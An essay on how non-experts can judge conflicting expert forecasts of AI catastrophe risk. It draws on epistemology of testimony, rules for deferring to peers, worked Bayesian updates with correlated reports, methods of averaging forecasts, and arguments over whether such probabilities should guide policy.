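Neither insiders nor sceptics have a good enough forecasting record for an outsider simply to adopt their probabilities, and few outsiders have time to become experts. In 2001 Alvin Goldman addressed this problem by asking how a novice who cannot judge a subject can choose between two supposed experts who contradict each other.

### Checks a non-specialist can make

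Goldman lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, how qualified judges rate them (including through credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

A novice usually can't test the premises of a technical argument but can watch how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other keeps leaving objections unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that speed and polish are poor signs of knowledge, because debaters and coached witnesses practise both.

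As an example of interests and biases, he cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Reports sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions 5% of the time, compared with 38% for reports sponsored by non-profit organisations. A bias that a whole field shares is harder for a novice to detect. For instance, researchers competing for money may habitually exaggerate the strength of their findings to outsiders.

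Goldman thinks past records may be the best evidence of who is an expert. Few people can work out today whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that date will know. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must have special knowledge, and the people they train probably have it too. But in *Track Records*, Huang built a computer model of a community whose members can see everyone's record perfectly, and found that, under plausible conditions, choosing whom to believe by their records made the community less accurate and stopped it from identifying the real experts.

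All five checks are possible for AI risk, though most of them fail to separate the two sides:

| Check | What an outsider can do | What it shows so far |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Follow a debate between informed opponents and note which objections go unanswered | Insiders have no agreed account of how everyone would die, and sceptics have no agreed reason why very capable AI would stay under control |
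| Agreement | Read surveys that reach beyond the AI safety community | Broad support for more research, none for a particular probability |
| Credentials | Look up awards and research | Turing Award winners on both sides |
| Interests | Find out who employs and funds each speaker | Money or reputation at stake on both sides |
| Past record | Compare dated forecasts with results | Some evidence about capabilities, almost none about catastrophe |

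Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more optimistic than Goldman. She argues that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can easily judge whom to trust, and she uses global warming to show how. Her criteria are expertise, honesty, responsibility in argument, and agreement among the experts who meet the other three. She ranks laypeople lowest in expertise, scientists in other fields higher, and researchers whose work their own field builds on highest. Signs of dishonesty include hidden conflicts of interest and a habit of misrepresenting opponents. Irresponsible experts repeat a claim without answering a refutation, refuse to share their data, or tell the press about a result before telling their colleagues.

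AI risk is a much harder case than global warming. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until trustworthy experts agree, but governments have to decide whether to regulate AI before then, and not regulating it is also a decision. AI companies would do badly on responsibility, since they withhold data and often announce results without peer review. They have some good reasons for this, such as speed and security, so outsiders should give less weight to claims they can't check without treating these practices as proof of bad faith.

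These methods may fail entirely in some fields. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, C. Thi Nguyen calls such fields cognitive islands, where only experts can recognise experts. Outsiders can judge a mechanic by whether the car gets fixed, but on a cognitive island they have no such test, and no neighbouring field has one either. Nguyen thinks morality and art may be islands. People there use their own beliefs about the subject to choose advisers, so someone with mistaken beliefs will tend to choose bad advisers, who then strengthen the mistakes. This can happen even to people who are diligent and honest.

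Nguyen calls a field that is hard but not impossible to check a *cognitive swamp*, and suggests that high finance was one before the mortgage crash. AI risk seems to be one too, since outsiders can check reported break-ins but not forecasts of extinction. By Nguyen's test, someone is probably a better judge than you if they keep producing arguments that you hadn't thought of and that change your mind after careful thought. An outsider could apply this test to authors on both sides, but would still have to rely on their own judgement of the arguments. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and recommends giving up on the problem of how novices can identify experts.

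### How far to defer

Suppose an outsider has found some people whose judgement deserves trust. Philosophers disagree about how far the outsider should then move towards them.

In 2007 David Christensen imagined two friends, equally good at arithmetic, who each work out one person's share of an evenly split restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen argued that both should lose confidence in their own answer, because each is equally likely to have made the mistake. Adam Elga argued the same year that people should give the view of an equally good judge as much weight as their own. Otherwise they could treat repeated disagreement as evidence that they were the better judge.

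Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) turns this into a rule for nearly every question. Lewis imagines Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good judges and disagree about whether a tree is an oak. After discussing all the evidence, Adam puts the chance at 80% and Beatrice at 40%. An onlooker who knows nothing else should say 60%. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too, since they also know that neither is more likely to be right. If Adam then raises the 60% because the leaves look like oak leaves to him, he counts the leaves twice, as they are already part of his 80%. When the other person knows far more, Lewis would defer completely, as someone with a sundial should accept the reading of an atomic clock.

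Lewis's rule also applies to the argument that AI safety researchers are in a bubble. He notes that people who dismiss experts as biased seldom show that they are less biased themselves, and asks them, "How are you better?" A critic who is right that the researchers are insular may still be a worse judge of AI than they are.

Thomas Kelly has argued that the evidence itself matters, as well as what people conclude from it. If Adam read the leaves correctly and Beatrice misread them, the leaves support Adam's answer, and splitting the difference ignores some of that support. But Beatrice feels just as sure as Adam that she read them correctly.

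In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that experts deserve deference only where their incentives reward being right. An amateur can't expect to beat the market price of a well-known share, because anyone who knew better could make money by trading. But officials at Japan's central bank would not have grown rich by improving its policy, so Yudkowsky felt entitled to side with the economists who thought that policy badly wrong, and he believes later events vindicated them. Lewis replies that people remember the mavericks who were right and forget the many who were wrong. He adds that even the best contrarians he knows of are wrong more often than not, though they do better than chance.

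An outsider who defers to experts must also decide who the experts are. In the early 1940s, most specialists in explosives would have said that a vastly more powerful explosive was not coming, while the physicists building the atomic bomb would have said that it was. Lewis's other example is closer to AI safety. Most philosophers are atheists, but most philosophers of religion, who know the arguments best, believe in God. Lewis discounts their agreement because believers are more likely to enter the field, and puts the chance that God exists at about 10%. For AI, the outsider's estimate depends almost entirely on the choice of experts. Someone who defers to the attendees of the Summit on Existential Security ends up near 25%, and someone who defers to the persuasion tournament's superforecasters ends up near 0.4%, though that figure is for a narrower outcome.

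Lewis suggests a compromise that suits AI risk better than either extreme. An outsider can use their own reasoning to divide the question into parts, then defer on each part to the people who know it best. His example is astronomers who wrongly thought space travel impossible. They agreed with rocket scientists about the speed a craft would need but knew little about whether a rocket could reach it. An outsider could likewise rely on machine-learning researchers for what AI will be able to do, security specialists for how easily it could break out of a laboratory, and epidemiologists for whether anyone would survive an engineered pandemic. Where nobody has a relevant record, such as on what goals a superintelligence would have, the outsider can do little but weigh the arguments and stay unsure.

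### When people report borrowed opinions

Deference can distort the average estimate that people defer to. Suppose Beatrice moves from 40% to 60% after hearing Adam's 80%, and tells people only the new figure. Charlie, whose own reading of the evidence also gives 40%, averages it with Adam's 80% and Beatrice's 60% and gets 60%, whereas the average of the three original judgements is 53%. Charlie's figure is too high because Beatrice's 60% is already an average of her original estimate and Adam's, so Adam's opinion counts one and a half times. In a large community that exchanges estimates for years, nobody could trace how often each original judgement had been counted.

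Lewis's remedy is to keep two probabilities, one based only on a person's own reading of the evidence and another that also takes other people's views into account. The second should guide the person's actions, but the first is more useful to others. One commenter on Lewis's essay traces the usual names for the two, "impressions" and "beliefs", to a 2008 discussion started by the computer scientist Hal Finney. Another commenter simulated a crowd of people guessing a cow's weight one after another, each mixing their own observation with the crowd's average so far. The more people deferred to that average, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight.

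Published estimates of AI risk seldom include both an independent figure and an adjusted one. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* is an exception. It assigns probabilities to 11 claims that would each undermine the case for disaster. These implied a risk of about 37.5%, but that seemed far too high to the author, who reduced it. An outsider collecting independent judgements should use the 37.5%. Surveys could ask respondents what they would have said if they had never heard anyone else's number, though many may no longer know.

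### A worked example

The inputs in this example are all assumptions. The claim is that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity. Before hearing from insiders, an outsider gives it a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99. Then 59 insiders, the number who made their Summit survey answers public, all say they expect such a catastrophe. The outsider assumes each insider would say this 60% of the time if the claim is true and 40% of the time if it is false, so each report has a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5.

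To update, the outsider multiplies the odds by 1.5 once for each independent report, then converts the result back into a probability. If the reports share sources, the effective number of judgements replaces 59:

new odds = old odds × 1.5^(effective number)

| How the 59 reports are related | Effective number | Odds multiply by | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 59 | About 25 billion | 99.9999996% |
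| Correlation of 0.2 | 4.7 | 6.7 | 6.3% |
| All repeat one source | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5% |

If the reports were independent, agreement among 59 people who are each only slightly more accurate than a coin toss would make an outsider almost certain of an event they had thought unlikely. No sensible outsider would accept that, so the assumption of independence must be badly wrong. But with a correlation of 0.2, the insiders' agreement still raises the outsider's probability of catastrophe to about six times its initial value.

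Using the effective number as an exponent is an approximation. It is exact if the reports are numbers whose errors follow a bell curve, with the same correlation between every pair whether the claim is true or false, but it can be far off for yes-or-no reports. In an earlier example, all the judges relied on the same evidence, which points the right way 75% of the time, and each judge was right 60% of the time. Each report has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the correlation between judges is 0.125. If 59 judges all agree, the approximation raises a probability of 1% to 15.5%. But their agreement shows only which way the shared evidence points, so the true likelihood ratio is 75/25, or 3, and the probability should rise to 2.9%. The approximation may give insiders too much credit when they all depend on the same evidence.

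The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at 59 insiders, a starting probability of 1%, a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.2.

| Input | Lower result | Higher result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of insiders | 10 insiders: 4.1% | 1,000 insiders: 7.1% |
| Starting probability | 0.1%: 0.7% | 5%: 26% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.1: 1.6% | 3: 63% |
| Correlation | 0.5: 2.2% | 0.05: 82% |

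Over these ranges, the correlation affects the result most, closely followed by the likelihood ratio, and the number of insiders hardly matters. An open letter with a thousand signatures should therefore change an outsider's probability barely more than one with sixty, unless the extra signatories come from different backgrounds or have seen different evidence. The correlations in the two expert panels described earlier were 0.55 for radioactive material and 0.32 for property investment, which would give adjusted probabilities of about 2% and 3%.

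Selection affects the likelihood ratio instead. If only believers join the field, the ratio falls to 1 and the estimate stays at 1%.

Outsiders also have to count the people who disagree. Suppose 20 sceptics say there will be no catastrophe. They are as reliable as the insiders, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2 with one another but are independent of the insiders' errors. Together they are worth about 4.2 independent reports, each of which divides the odds by 1.5. The estimate falls from 6.3% to 1.2%, so the 20 sceptics almost cancel the effect of the 59 insiders.

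### Combining forecasts that are already probabilities

In the worked example, each report was a simple yes. When forecasters give probabilities instead, an outsider can average them, but the result depends heavily on the kind of average. Suppose five people put a risk at 0.1%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 50%.

The mean of the five forecasts is 12.8%, and most of it comes from the person who said 50%. The median is 3%, and the *geometric mean of odds* is 3.1%. To calculate the geometric mean of odds, one converts each probability to odds, multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability. If the lowest forecast changes from 0.1% to one in a million, the mean hardly changes and the median stays the same, but the geometric mean of odds drops to 0.8%. High outliers dominate the mean, and a single person who is extremely sure of safety can pull down the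 geometric mean of odds, but neither has much effect on the median.

The choice of averaging method matters just as much with real forecasts. At the end of the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.12% and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. The arithmetic mean of these figures is about 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 1.7%.

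The right average depends on why the forecasters differ. If one of them has the correct theory and the outsider doesn't know which, the arithmetic mean is right, because it gives the chance of disaster across all the theories. If they are all judging the same situation with different random errors, the geometric mean of odds is usually better, because it gives about the same weight to an error that turns 1% into 0.1% as to one that turns 1% into 10%. The two sides in the collaboration disagreed about how the world works, which favours the arithmetic mean, though each side probably made random errors too.

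In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, and he thinks the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. He argues that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty about each step towards disaster spans several orders of magnitude. In the comments, he accepted that there was also a reasonable case for using simple means. That case is strong for anyone making a decision. In the earlier example with two reference classes, the risk was probably only 0.1%, but the chance of disaster they should plan for was still about 5%.

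Forecasters sometimes push an average towards 0% or 100%, which they call *extremising*. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each has a separate piece of evidence that moves them to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had both pieces of evidence would say about 84%. The Good Judgment Project used this adjustment successfully. Extremising helps only when people hold different information, because if both had seen the same evidence, 70% would be correct.

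Extremising can move estimates for rare events in the wrong direction, because the usual formulas push every probability away from 50%. If two people start at 1% and separate evidence moves each of them to 3%, combining their evidence gives about 9%. A formula that squares the odds would instead turn their average of 3% into 0.1%, below the 1% they started from. The adjustment has to push away from the starting probability, and people who disagree about AI risk also disagree about what that probability is.

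In 2017, Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a method for combining answers from a crowd whose members share much of their information. They asked people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others would answer, then chose the answer that was more popular than people had predicted. Their best-known question was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes, because Philadelphia is a large and famous city, and expect others to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg also expect most people to say yes. Suppose 65% say yes, but people predicted 75% on average. "No" then gets 35% when people expected 25%, so the method correctly picks "no" as the *surprisingly popular* answer. The method also did better than majority votes at judging skin lesions and the prices of artworks.

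A survey of insiders could easily add the second question. If many of them privately doubted the danger but believed their colleagues were sure of it, doubt would be surprisingly popular. The method assumes that some people in the crowd know the truth and understand why others get it wrong. It can reveal knowledge that only a minority holds, but not knowledge that nobody in the crowd has. For the same reason, it cannot recover the views of people who never joined the field.

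### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that every estimate of the risk of extinction through AI relies on guesses, so even a careful calculation may be useless. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with similar past cases, a reliable theory or a proven record. Car insurers have similar past cases. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. AI forecasters have neither similar past cases nor a reliable theory, so they could justify their estimates only with a proven record.

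Narayanan and Kapoor show why a forecaster's track record can't justify very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other never goes below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. The first would need to make about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of getting the better score under a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score. So nobody could tell from scores that a forecaster overestimates tiny risks. The common rule also gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to err on the high side.

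The calculation is correct, but it applies less well to the main dispute, which is between estimates of around 1% and estimates of 10% or more. If someone gives each of 29 unrelated events a 10% chance and none of them happens, that is already fairly good evidence of overestimation, because it would occur less than 5% of the time if 10% were right. This test is hard to apply to AI because nobody has 29 events similar enough to extinction to be worth scoring.

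Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. They believe a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions have to justify their numbers. They would prefer policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they think restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens says they later recommended reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient. She agrees that AI may not transform the labour market by 2035, but thinks they neglect how much it might eventually change.

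A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, they cannot be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or that restrictions would increase the risk. The reader added that a good policy should also work if the risk turns out to be high. The reply is convincing, because calling a risk negligible is itself an estimate, only a vaguer one. When researchers asked 23 NATO officers what percentages they attached to phrases such as "highly likely", the answers varied widely, so replacing numbers with words would hide the disagreement without resolving it.

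Another reader pointed out that any single probability of doom mixes the danger of the technology with a guess about how people will respond to it. An estimate of asteroid risk can leave out human action, but AI risk exists only because of what people do. It has no natural baseline without precautions, since companies try to make their systems controllable simply in order to sell them. Policymakers would learn more from two estimates, one with a proposed policy and one without, because the difference between them is the policy's estimated effect.

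Some writers think uncertainty alone is a reason to act. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that people who dismiss AI risk must either be confident that it is negligible or think a non-negligible risk should be ignored, and that both positions are unreasonable. This is a better argument for research than for any particular restriction, because research is useful whether the risk is large or small, but a restriction could backfire. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available but notes that policymakers can ask experts for more than probabilities. An outsider can at least replace a single figure with a range, such as the 1.5% to 6.3% from the worked example.

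The width of the range matters only if the decision would change somewhere within it. A doctoral researcher whose work Marcus has quoted recommends finding the probability at which the decision would change before estimating the risk. Suppose that an AI catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and that a safety programme costing $100 billion would halve its probability. The programme is worth its price if the risk is above 0.2%, because half of 0.2% of $100 trillion is $100 billion. A ban that also halved the risk but cost $10 trillion would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 20%. An outsider who puts the risk at 1.5% and another who puts it at 6.3% should both support the programme and oppose the ban, so they don't need to settle their disagreement.

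This approach stops working if the possible loss has no limit. Some people regard extinction as almost infinitely bad because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. The threshold then falls to almost zero, and even a one-in-a-billion risk would justify the ban. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything they might give up on earth. A better estimate wouldn't help an outsider who reasons this way, because any estimate above zero would lead to the same decision.
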